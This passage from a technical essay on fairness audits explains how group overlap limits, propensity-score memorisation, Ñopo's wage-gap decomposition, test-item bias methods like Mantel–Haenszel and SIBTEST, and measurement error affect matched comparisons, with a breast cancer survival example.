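D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, worked out how similar two groups must be for everyone to have counterparts. They wrote about treated and untreated patients, but the mathematics holds for any two groups. Their condition, *strict overlap*, is that every person's propensity score $e(x)$ stays away from 0 and 1 by some fixed margin $\eta$:

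$$\eta \le e(x) \le 1-\eta$$

With groups of equal size and a margin of 0.1, no profile can be more than nine times as common in one group as in the other. Because this applies to every profile, it also limits how much the groups can differ overall.

The argument has three steps:

- For each profile, take the ratio of its frequency in one group to its frequency in the other. The ratio lies between 1/9 and 9 and has an average of 1 across the second group, so its variance can be at most $1/(\eta(1-\eta)) - 4$, or 7.1.
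- Combine the features into a single score, using any weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between the groups' average scores is at most √7.1 = 2.67 times the score's standard deviation.
- Choose the weights so that the score runs in a straight line from one group's centre to the other's. Its gap is then the distance between the centres. If the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, so does the score, and the distance is at most 2.67.

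This limit does not grow with the number of features, so if there are $p$ of them, they have to share it. In general the average difference between the feature means is at most

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left|\mu_0^{(k)}-\mu_1^{(k)}\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4}$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most. (The paper computes the limit using each group's own variance and keeps the smaller result. The second square root is for equal groups.) For uncorrelated features $\lambda$ is 1, which gives these limits:

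| Features | Largest average difference, margin 0.1 | Largest average difference, margin 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.67 | 2.46 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A hundred uncorrelated features that each differ by 0.3 exceed the limit of 0.27, so some people must have scores below 0.1 or above 0.9. If every pair of those features had a correlation of 0.3, $\lambda$ would be about 31 and the limit would rise to 1.48, which hardly restricts anything. The theorem is most restrictive when there are many features and each adds information the others don't.

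Staying under the limit doesn't establish overlap. The 16 normal features above are well within it, yet 12% of people fall outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if a normally distributed feature differs between the groups at all, strict overlap fails for every margin, because far enough into the tail nearly everyone belongs to one group. But this affects few people when the difference is small.

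The result creates a dilemma for matching. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding features makes it more plausible that the analyst has accounted for everything relevant, but also makes group membership easier to predict. An auditor who adds every available column may therefore find no comparable people in the two groups.

But Adult has only 14 features. Even with a margin as small as 0.01 and Adult's unequal groups, the groups would have to differ by more than 0.85 standard deviations on average across 14 uncorrelated features before the theorem ruled out overlap. A single feature could still separate the groups, but the number of features is no reason to expect that.

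D'Amour and colleagues also show that under strict overlap, no classifier can have an accuracy above $1-\eta$. If a classifier could identify race perfectly in Adult, $\eta$ would have to be zero, and Wang and colleagues would have been right to stop. Whether they were right depends on how they measured the classifier's performance.

### Was the separation in Adult real?

For Adult and German Credit, the propensity model was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 1.00 for both groups in both datasets. F1 combines the share of a group's members that the model identifies with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct, and 1.00 means no mistakes. For their models that predict ventilation in intensive-care patients and re-arrest in criminal defendants, they describe five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly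 scores a model on people left out of its training, but they describe no such check for the propensity models.

That omission matters because a forest can get a perfect score on its own training data even if the features are random numbers. Unless someone limits its depth, a decision tree keeps splitting people by their features until each subset contains members of only one group. This is always possible if no two people from different groups have identical features. A person with the random number 0.4172 ends up in a tiny subset of their own group, and the tree predicts their group by looking up that subset's label.

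A forest weakens this effect without removing it. Each tree usually trains on a random sample drawn with replacement, which includes any given person about 63% of the time. The trees that trained on that person vote for the correct group, and the votes of the other 37% are guesses. Suppose 10% of the people are Black and the features are pure noise. A Black person's average score would be about 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.10 = 0.67, and a white person's would be 0.37 × 0.10 = 0.04. A plot would show two clusters with almost nobody in between, and F1 would round to 1.00. Wang and colleagues took this pattern as evidence of "significant systematic differences".

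The settings they list for these two forests are 100 trees and no depth limit. Where they did limit the depth, to 10, in the intensive-care data, the average F1 of the two groups was 0.83. The recidivism data from COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, offers the clearest comparison, since they tried three models on the same people:

| Model predicting race in COMPAS | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.63 |
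| AdaBoost with decision trees | 0.97 |
| Random forest | 0.97 |

The gap could arise because race depends on combinations of features that logistic regression can't use, as in the education example, or because the tree-based models memorised the defendants. Scoring the models on held-out people would distinguish these explanations, since only a real pattern would still help predict race. I think memorisation more likely explains most of the gap, because COMPAS has only seven features in this analysis, and the few defendants of different races with identical values could account for the missing 0.03.

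Memorisation also affects which people the analyst pairs. If a forest has memorised nearly everyone's group, some people may have intermediate scores because of quirks of the forest, and matching on those scores would select people because of those quirks.

### The survey weight

One of the strongest predictors of race in Adult was "fnlwgt", the census sampling weight, which estimates how many people in the population a record stands for. Wang and colleagues list it with age, working hours and capital gains as features that contribute heavily to predicting both race and income. They say this "matches the common sense", although a larger sampling weight doesn't cause a person to earn more.

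The weight could help a model predict race in two ways. The Census Bureau adjusts the weights to make the survey's totals agree with population estimates by race, age and sex, so they contain some real information about race. They also take more than 20,000 different values, so a deep tree can use them much like serial numbers to look up almost anyone.

The weight column doesn't belong in a check of whether people are comparable, because two people with the same age, education, job and hours are still comparable if their records have different weights. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) drops the weight before modelling, along with race itself and a duplicate education column, leaving 11 features.

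### What other results suggest

*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) reports how accurately a linear model could infer race and sex from the other features and the outcome. Its accuracy for race was 0.90 in Adult and 0.61 in COMPAS, and the paper concludes that race is identifiable in Adult but much less so in COMPAS.

A model that always answered "white" would be right for 89.9% of Wang and colleagues' 46,447 people. Always answering "Black" would be right for 59% of the defendants in their COMPAS data. If the linear model had to separate these same groups, it barely beat always guessing the larger group in either dataset. If it had to separate white people from everyone else in Adult, that guess would be right about 85% of the time, and the model's gain would be around five points.

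*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) tested methods for inferring a hidden attribute, such as race or gender, of people in a model's training data. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the published methods in three of four settings, including race in 2019 census data.

A linear model has too few parameters to memorise tens of thousands of people, so its accuracy on new people should be close to 0.90. It can miss combinations of features, and an accuracy near the base rate doesn't prove that every Black person has white counterparts. But an accuracy that low would be surprising if the forest's perfect separation came from anything other than memorisation or the survey weight. The groups in Adult probably overlap a good deal. The exclusion of German Credit is equally unproven, because it rests on the same kind of forest and only 1,000 people.

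In Adult, the linear model identified people's sex with an accuracy of 0.84, whereas always guessing "man" would be right about two thirds of the time. One reason is that the feature for people's relationship to their household has separate categories for "husband" and "wife". Almost no women are recorded as husbands, so matching on this feature would leave married men without female counterparts. The analyst can fix this by merging the two categories into "married".

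An analyst who wants to use a flexible model for propensity scores can avoid this in a few ways. The simplest is *cross-fitting*, which splits the people into, say, five parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other four. With a random forest, the analyst can also score each person using only the trees that did not train on them. Shuffling the group labels before refitting the model shows what the plot looks like when the features contain no information about group membership. If the shuffled groups separate as cleanly as the real ones, the separation is an artefact.

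### Dropping features or dropping people

Often the result is partial overlap, where many people have counterparts in the other group and some don't. Before dropping anyone, the analyst should ask whether each feature is needed. D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove information that predicts the group but isn't needed to make the comparison valid. The survey weight in Adult is a good candidate for removal.

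But the audited model may use such a feature even if it has no bearing on the outcome. In a simulated task from *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026), four language models chose which of two patients to treat first. Some fields varied with a hidden group label but did not predict risk. The models still relied on these fields after seeing eighty labelled examples. Giving a patient the other group's values for them changed that patient's chance of being chosen by 21 to 29 percentage points on average. A regression fitted to the same examples did not use these fields.

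Matching patients on those fields would hide this effect, much as matching on neighbourhood hides redlining. So leaving out a feature that predicts only the group improves overlap and keeps this kind of unfairness visible.

Asking a narrower question can also help. Testing whether Black people receive the same predictions as similar white people requires a white counterpart for each Black person, but not the reverse. D'Amour and colleagues note that this kind of comparison only requires the propensity score to stay away from 1. That is much easier to satisfy in Adult, which has nine white people for every Black person.

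If some people still have no counterparts, the usual remedy is *trimming*, or dropping everyone whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. A person with score $e$ adds to the variance of the estimated difference in proportion to $1/(e(1-e))$. This is 4 for a score of 0.5, 11 for 0.1 and 101 for 0.01, so a few people with extreme scores can make the estimate unreliable. In 2009, Richard Crump and three co-authors proposed a well-known rule that minimises the variance by dropping people for whom this quantity is more than twice its average among those who remain. They found that keeping scores between 0.1 and 0.9 was a good approximation to the rule in many cases.

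The approximation suits groups of similar size. It would be a poor choice for Adult because the average score there is 0.10, so a cut-off of 0.1 could discard around half the dataset even if race were almost unrelated to the features. The full rule adapts the cut-off to the scores. If most people score about 0.10, the average of $1/(e(1-e))$ is about 11, and the analyst drops only people below roughly 0.05.

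With many features, trimming can leave very few people. D'Amour and colleagues prove that the share of people with scores between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ is at most the ideal classifier's error rate divided by $\eta$. In the example with a hundred features, the error rate is 6.7%, so at most 67% of people can remain when $\eta = 0.1$, and 21% actually do.

Trimming also changes whom the result applies to. A finding that the model treats the remaining people equally doesn't extend to those the analyst removed, unless the analyst assumes that the gap is the same for everyone. Analysts should therefore report how many people they dropped from each group and describe them by features such as age and occupation, as well as by propensity score.

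### Counting the people without a match

The economist Hugo Ñopo published a method in 2008 that keeps unmatched people in the account. He designed it for the wage gap between men and women. The analyst matches men and women who have exactly the same combination of features, sets aside those without a match, and splits the gap into four parts:

$$\Delta = \Delta_M + \Delta_F + \Delta_X + \Delta_0$$

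$$\Delta_M = s_m\left(\bar{y}_m^{\,out} - \bar{y}_m^{\,in}\right) \qquad \Delta_F = s_w\left(\bar{y}_w^{\,in} - \bar{y}_w^{\,out}\right)$$

$$\Delta_X = \bar{y}_m^{\,in} - \tilde{y}_m \qquad \Delta_0 = \tilde{y}_m - \bar{y}_w^{\,in}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is an average wage, "in" and "out" mark people with and without a match, and $s_m$ and $s_w$ are the shares of men and women who are unmatched. $\tilde{y}_m$ is what matched men would earn on average if they had the same mix of features as matched women.

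An invented workforce of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with occupation as the only feature, shows how it works.

| Occupation | Men | Men's hourly wage | Women | Women's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 400 | $20 | 200 | $18 |
| Shop work | 400 | $12 | 600 | $10 |
| Management | 200 | $30 | 0 | – |
| Domestic work | 0 | – | 200 | $7 |

Men earn $18.80 on average and women $11.00, a gap of $7.80. The 800 men in office and shop work average $16, and the 800 women there average $12. If those men were spread across the two occupations as the women are, they would average $14. The four parts are:

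- $\Delta_M$: 20% of men are managers and earn $14 more than the matched men, which adds $2.80.
- $\Delta_F$: 20% of women do domestic work and earn $5 less than the matched women, which adds $1.00.
- $\Delta_X$: matched men are more often in office work, which adds $2.00.
- $\Delta_0$: men earn more than women in the same occupation, which adds $2.00.

A matched comparison would show only the last $2.00, about a quarter of the gap. Nearly half of the gap, $3.80, comes from people with no counterpart. If the employer refuses to promote women, the effect appears in $\Delta_M$, and an auditor who discards the managers would miss it.

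The older approach, the Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, fits a separate wage regression for each sex and uses the two regressions to divide the gap into explained and unexplained parts. It would include the managers, but only by extrapolating a female manager's wage from those of women in other jobs.

Ñopo applied his method to data on Peruvian workers from 1986 to 2000. Some of the gender wage gap came from men with combinations of characteristics that no woman in the data had, and a substantial unexplained gap remained among workers who did have matches.

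The same formula works for a model's decisions if $y$ is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 otherwise. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, for example, a standard gradient-boosting model trained on Adult has a demographic parity gap of 9.5 points between white and non-white people. The four parts would show how much of that gap comes from people with the same recorded features and how much from people with no match.

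Exact matching avoids the memorisation problem because it has no model to overfit, but categories that are too fine cause a similar problem. Suppose 10% of the people with some combination of features are Black. If the file contains only five people with that combination, the chance that none of them is Black is 0.9⁵, or 59%. In that case, the analyst would count the white people among them as unmatched, even though comparable Black people exist outside the sample. Using broader age bands or fewer occupations gives more people a match, but the matched people are less alike. The analyst should repeat the decomposition with coarser and finer categories and report how much the unmatched shares change.

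## School test questions: matching on a score that contains error

Even when everyone has a match, two people with the same recorded value may not be alike. School testing is a good place to study this problem because test makers match students on a score they know contains error, and they can estimate how much.

### How test makers look for unfair questions

Suppose students in group A answer a maths question correctly more often than students in group B. The question may be unfair to group B, for example because it is written in difficult English. Or group A may know more maths, a difference that test makers call *impact*. To distinguish between these explanations, test makers compare students with the same total score. If a gap remains, the question shows *differential item functioning* ("item" means question), and reviewers judge whether it is unfair.

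Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, explain how Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large US test maker, does this. It uses the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, a way of combining several two-by-two tables that Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied to test questions. Here is an invented question:

| Total score | Group A, right answers | Group B, right answers |
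|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Middle | 120 of 200 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| High | 160 of 200 (80%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| All | 320 of 500 (64%) | 230 of 500 (46%) |

In each row, the analyst multiplies group A's right answers by group B's wrong ones and divides by the number of students in the row. The sum of these is the top of a fraction. The bottom is the same sum with right and wrong swapped:

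$$\frac{\frac{40\times140}{300}+\frac{120\times100}{400}+\frac{160\times30}{300}}{\frac{60\times60}{300}+\frac{80\times100}{400}+\frac{40\times70}{300}} = \frac{64.7}{41.3} = 1.56$$

Among students with similar totals, the odds of a right answer are 1.56 times as high in group A as in the other group. Matching has cut the gap from 18 points to 10, and the p-value is about 0.001. ETS's flagging rules, which Zwick (2012) examined in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, depend on both the size of the difference and its statistical significance.

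The method can only find questions that are more unfair than the rest. If every question were equally unfair to group B, that group's totals would fall too, and no question would stand out.

### Why students with equal scores can differ

A student's score is a true score plus an error, from lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep. *Reliability*, $r$, is the share of the variation in scores within a group that comes from true scores. The best estimate of a student's true score therefore lies between the observed score $x$ and the average of the student's group, $\mu_g$:

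$$E[T \mid x, g] = \mu_g + r\,(x-\mu_g) = r\,x + (1-r)\,\mu_g$$

For two students with the same $x$, the first term is the same. Subtracting leaves

$$E[T \mid x, A] - E[T \mid x, B] = (1-r)(\mu_A-\mu_B) = (1-r)\,D$$

With a reliability of 0.8 and group means one standard deviation apart, students from different groups who have the same test score differ in expected true score by 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose group A averages 60 and group B averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. A student who scores 55 has an expected true score of 56 in group A and 54 in group B. Measurement error probably lowered the group A student's score slightly and raised the group B student's score slightly.

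More overlap wouldn't remove this difference, even with thousands of students from both groups at every score. Comparing the matched students' recorded scores wouldn't reveal it either, because those are identical.

The derivation assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores, and that reliability is the same in both groups. It also assumes that expected true scores rise in a straight line with observed scores, which holds if true scores and errors are normally distributed. If group B's reliability were 0.7, the difference would be 2.5 points at a score of 55 and 4 points at 70. The analyst needs to use the reliability within each group. Reliability calculated over both groups together would be 0.84, because the gap between the groups adds to the variation in true scores, and the formula would then give 1.6 points instead of 2.

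### When this causes false alarms

Whether a fair question looks unfair depends on how the questions work. In the simplest model of a test, the *Rasch model*, a student of ability $\theta$ has odds of $e^{\theta-b}$ of getting a question of difficulty $b$ right. Among students who got exactly one of two questions right, the odds that it was the first are

$$\frac{e^{\theta-b_1}}{e^{\theta-b_2}} = e^{\,b_2-b_1}$$

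Group A's students may still be stronger than those in group B with the same total, but this has no effect on which questions they got right. Shealy and Stout (1991), in *A Procedure to Detect Item Bias Present Simultaneously in Several Items*, credit Holland and Thayer with proving that the Mantel–Haenszel method fully compensates for the ability difference in this case, as long as the question under study counts towards the total.

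Real questions also differ in *discrimination*, how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability. Ability then no longer cancels out, and the stronger of two students with equal totals is more likely to have got the discriminating questions right. These questions seem to favour group A even if they are fair. Because the totals are equal, other questions must seem to favour group B. Magis and De Boeck (2014), in *Type I error inflation in DIF identification with Mantel-Haenszel*, trace false alarms to a group difference in ability combined with unequal discrimination.

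*Detecting Differential Item Functioning* (Diaz, Brooks and Johanson, 2021) simulated a 50-question test with no unfair questions, 10,000 times for each setting. It also tried the likelihood ratio test, which fits a model of the whole test and checks whether one question needs different parameters for each group. The table gives the share of fair questions flagged at the 5% level when questions differed in discrimination.

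| Students per group | Gap in mean ability | Mantel–Haenszel | Likelihood ratio, correct model | Likelihood ratio, model with equal discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 4.9% | 4.5% | 7.3% |
| 500 | 0.5 SD | 5.1% | 5.3% | 13.1% |
| 500 | 1 SD | 4.9% | 5.9% | 21.2% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 SD | 5.1% | 6.3% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 SD | 5.2% | 7.5% | 34.7% |

The Mantel–Haenszel rate barely changes, probably because a test this long has high reliability (roughly 0.9) and because the researchers chose the question to study at random each time. Highly discriminating questions could have had more false alarms without changing the average much.

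Other simulations found problems under harsher conditions. Christine DeMars, in *Modification of the Mantel-Haenszel and Logistic Regression DIF Procedures* (2009), reported inflated false alarm rates with large mean differences, short tests and large samples. Roussos and Stout's 1996 simulations allowed for guessing, and Diaz and colleagues recount that false alarms rose above the intended rate only when the groups differed in ability. *Effect of Unequal Variances in Proficiency Distributions on Type-I Error* (2005) found that unequal spreads of ability made false alarms more common, most of all with 21 questions and 2,000 students. Riley (2011), in *Considering Large Group Differences in Ability in DIF Analysis*, found few false alarms even with very large group differences, but theory predicts this result because the data followed the Rasch model.

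Results from real exams are harder to interpret. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the US test maker ACT, found that highly discriminating questions more often favoured white students, while less discriminating ones more often favoured minority students. We would expect imperfect matching to produce this pattern. But ACT's follow-up simulation produced no more false alarms than expected, so imperfect matching may not be the cause. ACT also noted that if only about 5% of questions are flagged, many of the flags could be false.

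The Rasch model's protection usually doesn't apply outside testing. If an auditor matches borrowers on a credit score and compares how often they repay, the full $(1-r)D$ applies because repayment isn't part of the score.

### The correction in SIBTEST

Shealy and Stout designed a procedure, now called SIBTEST, that leaves the suspect questions out of the matching score and corrects for error in that score. At each score, it estimates each group's expected true score, takes the midpoint of the two, and adjusts each group's results to what they would be at that midpoint.

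In the example, students who score 55 have an expected true score of 56 in group A and 54 in group B. Suppose 52% of these students in group A and 48% in group B answer a separate question correctly, and that this share rises by 2 percentage points for each point of true score. To compare the groups at the midpoint of their true scores, 55, the analyst subtracts 2 percentage points from group A and adds 2 to group B. This brings both groups to 50% and removes the false gap of 4 percentage points.

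The correction requires each group's mean score and the reliability of the matching score. Stout and Roussos's *SIBTEST* estimates reliability from how consistently students answer different questions. If the true reliability is 0.8 but the estimate is 0.9, the correction removes only half of the false gap. An estimate of 0.7 would remove too much and make the question look unfair to group A.

The analyst also needs a set of questions already known to be fair. Shealy and Stout call this issue "extremely difficult to frame philosophically" and leave it to experts or outside data. In their simulations, with 1,000 to 3,000 students per group and ability gaps of up to one standard deviation, the false-alarm rates of both their method, SIBTEST, and Mantel–Haenszel stayed reasonably close to 5%. Each setting had only 100 trials, though, so a true rate of 8% would have been hard to tell from 5%.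 Narayanan and Swaminathan (1994), in *Performance of the Mantel-Haenszel and simultaneous item bias procedures*, found slightly too many false alarms with SIBTEST but no notable excess with Mantel–Haenszel. Later versions of SIBTEST replaced the straight-line correction with a curved one.

### The same error in a prediction model

Machine-learning models have this problem too, even if noise affects everyone equally. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, considered an outcome that depends on a true feature in the same way for both groups, $y=\beta z+\alpha$. The model sees only $z$ plus random noise, but has unlimited training data. Noise flattens the line that best fits the data, which pulls predictions towards the overall average. The model therefore underestimates the group with the higher mean and overestimates the other. For one feature, the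 gap between the groups' average errors is

$$\left|\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_z^2+\sigma_u^2}\;\beta\;(\mu_1-\mu_0)\right|$$

where $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma_z^2$ that of the true feature. The fraction is one minus the reliability in both groups together, so this is $(1-r)D$ again, times the feature's effect.

In their example, the groups have means of 1 and 4, $y$ equals $z$, and the fraction is 3/11. The model overestimates the first group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the second by 0.55, a gap of 0.82. Squared errors also differ if the groups have different variances or sizes. Here the sizes differ, and the line fits the larger group better.

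Khani and Liang added noise to the features in three real datasets. The gap in average errors grew where the groups had different means, but not between male and female law students, whose means were similar.

An audit can miss this gap in errors if it matches people on their recorded features. When the model uses only those features, people with identical records always get identical predictions, so matching shows no difference in treatment.

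Giving the model each person's group removes the gap in average errors, but in the example it makes predictions for two people with the same true value differ by 1.8. SIBTEST also uses group averages, but only to check a test question. An admissions office that used them to rank applicants would rank two people with equal scores differently because of their group.

### Features recorded less completely for one group

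Missing records usually shift values in one direction, whereas random noise raises some and lowers others. US government agencies can see the medical claims of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but often not those of people with private insurance. A privately insured mother who had mental health treatment may therefore have the same zero in the file as someone who had none.

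Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, tested the effect with birth records from a US county. They trained a model to predict which newborns child protective services would remove from their families within three years. They then set the behavioural health features to zero for all mothers not on Medicaid and retrained the model. Families on Medicaid then appeared about 10% more often among those the model ranked as highest risk. The original records were probably already incomplete, so the true effect may be larger.

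The usual remedies for missing data did badly:

- Dropping the health features reversed the disparity for Medicaid families but sharply increased the selection of Black families when the model flagged less than about 7% of all families.
- In data on criminal defendants, replacing every zero in the count of prior offences with an estimate also replaced the many true zeros, and the group with incomplete records went from under-selected to over-selected.
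- Training only on defendants with a count above zero gave the correct coefficients, but the disparity grew, because the model still had to make predictions from incomplete records.

The researchers' own method did better. It corrects the training for missing values and then replaces each zero with the average true value among people recorded as zero. That average depends on the *reporting rate*, the share of people whose value reaches the file. Suppose privately insured mothers have 0.6 recorded visits on average and 70% of them have none. If the reporting rate is 50%, another 0.6 visits per mother are missing, and spreading them over the 70% gives 0.86 visits each. A rate of 80% gives only 0.21. To tell which rate is right, we need either an assumption, such as that values go missing at random within each group, or data from outside the file, such as insurance claims.

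Arrest records have a similar defect, since police don't detect the same share of offences in every group. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) used partly simulated data to study four risk assessment tools in current use. Unequal arrest rates affected the scores from all four tools, and Black people were disproportionately affected.

### More people or better measurements

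Testing more students doesn't reduce the false gap, because $(1-r)D$ doesn't depend on the number of students, but it does make the gap look more certain. Testing the same students again and averaging their scores does reduce it. If the errors are independent, averaging two tests raises reliability from 0.80 to 0.89 and reduces the difference in true scores between matched students from 2 points to 1.1. Averaging four tests raises reliability to 0.94 and reduces the difference to 0.6 points.

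The next table shows how often a simple test at the 5% level, with no correction, would flag the fair question from the SIBTEST example.

| Matched pairs | Matched on one test | On the average of two | On the average of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 24% | 11% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 17% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 60% | 22% |

Repeated measurements also show how large the error is, because the correlation between two equivalent tests estimates their reliability. Khani and Liang recommend repeated measurements for this reason. They also note that neither more data nor a separate model for each group would solve the problem.

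Repeating a measurement works only if the errors differ each time. A student who struggles with the English in one maths test will struggle with it in the next, and a second copy of the Medicaid file will omit the same private treatment. These cases need a different measurement, such as a test in the student's first language or private insurance claims for a sample of mothers.

Sometimes the record is exact but means different things in different groups. Shen (2024), in *Differential Expressiveness*, gives the example of Advanced Placement exams, which US high school students pay to take after college-level courses. A poorer student may take the same courses as a richer one and do equally well, but sit fewer exams because of the fees. An admissions office that counts exams would do better to record courses and grades.

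## Breast cancer survival: choosing which features to make equal

Even with perfect records, an analyst has to decide which features to match on, and that choice can greatly change the gap between two groups. Breast cancer is a good example. In the US, the age-adjusted death rate from breast cancer is 40% higher for Black women than for white women, according to *Racial Disparities in Receipt of Guideline-Concordant Care in Older Adults*. Black women might be sicker by the time they are diagnosed, or they might receive worse treatment afterwards, and it takes more than one comparison to separate these explanations.

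### Three matches

In *Characteristics associated with differences in survival among black and white women*, Silber and colleagues (2013) compared 7,375 Black women with three sets of 7,375 white women, chosen from a pool of 99,898. All were at least 65, had Medicare (the US public insurance for older people) and were diagnosed between 1991 and 2005. Each set of white women matched the Black women on more features than the set before.

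| Features made equal | Gap in five-year survival (95% interval) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Age, year of diagnosis, region | 12.9 points (11.5 to 14.5) | Do Black women with breast cancer die sooner than white women of the same age, time and place? |
| Also the tumour's stage, size and type, and other illnesses | 4.4 points (2.8 to 5.8) | Do they die sooner than white women who were equally ill at diagnosis? |
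| Also surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy | 3.6 points (2.3 to 4.9) | Does a gap remain when the recorded treatment was the same too? |

The Black women are the same in every row, and 55.9% of them survived for five years. The white group changes from row to row, and its survival rate falls from 68.8% to about 60.3% and then 59.5% as its members become more like the Black women.

Condition at diagnosis therefore accounts for 8.5 of the 12.9 points. Care before diagnosis also differed. In the first match, 23.5% of the Black women and 35.7% of the white women had had breast screening, and 80.5% of the Black women and 88.5% of the white women had seen a primary care doctor, according to The ASCO Post's *Difference in Breast Cancer Survival Between Black and White Women*.

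A health official who wants to measure the whole disparity after diagnosis needs the first match. MDedge's *Racial discrepancy in breast cancer survival examined* reports a gap of about three years of life in that match. A hospital that wants to check its own doctors needs the second match, because its doctors can't change how ill a patient is when she arrives. The Black women in that match were less likely to be treated (87.4%, against 91.8% of the white women) and waited longer for treatment (29.2 days on average, against 22.8).

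Yet treatment accounts for only 0.8 points of the survival gap, and this figure depends on the order of the matches. In the first match, 12.6% of Black women and 5.9% of white women had no recorded treatment, a difference of 6.7 points. Matching on illness cuts this to 4.4 points, because white women who were as ill as the Black women went untreated more often than the white women in the first match. Any deaths that resulted from the other 2.3 points of the treatment difference count towards illness rather than treatment.

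Treatment also works better on cancers that doctors find early. Suppose it raises five-year survival by 40 percentage points for early cancers and 10 for late ones, and Black women receive it 10 percentage points less often. If half of their cancers are early, unequal treatment lowers their five-year survival by 0.10 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10) = 2.5 points. If 80% were early, it would lower it by 3.4 points. Silber and colleagues also noted that treatment might matter more if Black women's cancers were less advanced at diagnosis.

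The data don't explain the last 3.6 points. In an editorial that appears in MDedge's *Conclusions can be questioned*, Mandelblatt, Sheppard and Neugut pointed out that the records don't show the quality of treatment, whether patients kept to it, or how well doctors and patients communicated. Two women with the same entry for chemotherapy may have received quite different care.

Evidence from the US Military Health System, where Black and white patients have equal access to care, suggests that access explains some of the survival gap but not all of it. *Equal access, unequal outcomes?* pooled six studies and found that Black women's odds of dying were 1.20 times those of white women, before any adjustment. In Silber's first match, Black women's odds of dying within five years were about 1.7 times those of white women, though this comparison is rough because ages and follow-up times differ.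 In the three military studies that compared the two groups directly, no significant difference remained after adjustment for demographics and characteristics of the cancer.

### A causal diagram

A simple diagram shows what each match removes:

$$\text{race} \to \text{earlier care} \to \text{condition at diagnosis} \to \text{treatment} \to \text{survival}$$

Each arrow means that one thing affects the next, and some arrows skip steps. Condition affects survival directly, since very ill women die sooner even with good treatment. Race can affect treatment directly if doctors treat equally ill women differently. Matching on a feature removes the part of the gap that arises through that feature, so the second match removes the effect of unequal screening and keeps the effect of unequal treatment.

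A feature can have any of these roles:

- It may be a legitimate reason for the decision. Doctors should consider a tumour's stage when they choose a treatment.
- It may result from earlier unequal treatment, as a late stage does if a woman had no access to screening.
- It may be a stand-in for the group, with little bearing on the decision otherwise. Hair colour would be one in an audit of police searches.

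Cancer stage is a legitimate reason to treat women differently, but it is also a result of unequal care. Suppose doctors give chemotherapy to 80% of women with late cancers and 20% of women with early ones, whatever their race. If half of Black women and 30% of white women have late cancers, 50% of Black women and 38% of white women receive chemotherapy. An auditor who ignored stage would find a 12-point gap and might accuse the doctors of overtreating Black women. Comparing women at the same stage would correctly clear the doctors, but it would also hide the failure to find Black women's cancers earlier. Whether to match on stage therefore depends on whether the auditor is checking the doctors who choose the treatment or those responsible for finding the cancers.

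Matching on condition at diagnosis can also introduce an error. If a white woman had regular screening and her cancer was still diagnosed late, it may have grown unusually fast. A Black woman's equally late cancer may have grown slowly but gone undetected because she wasn't screened. The white woman would then have the worse outlook, and the 4.4-point gap would be too small. Silber's team limited this problem by matching on the tumour's grade and type, but a hidden factor can still make people with equal records differ, as Kruskal objected about Berkeley.

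### Conditional demographic parity

*Conditional demographic parity* means that two groups have equal decision rates among people with the same values of chosen "legitimate" features, $L$:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=0, L=l) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Z=1, L=l)$$

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, require this for every value $l$ that occurs in both groups. Their invented example is a lender:

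| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

At every income level, the lender approves men 20 percentage points more often than women. The demographic parity gap is still zero because the women's higher incomes exactly offset this difference.

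An auditor who wants a single figure has to combine the gaps at the different levels. At Berkeley, weighting departments by their total number of applicants gave a gap of about 4 points in favour of women, partly because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. Ghassemi and colleagues use distances, which can't be negative. With the same weights, the average distance at Berkeley is 6.4 points. The first figure is better for judging whether women lost out overall. The second is better for finding departments that treated the sexes differently, although chance alone pushes it above zero.

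Under the paper's definition, the user decides which features are legitimate, so a lender could pass the test by calling a stand-in for sex legitimate.

### Included-variable bias

Leaving out a relevant feature causes *omitted-variable bias*, as in the chemotherapy example. The legal scholar Ian Ayres named the opposite mistake, adjusting for a feature that shouldn't count, *included-variable bias*.

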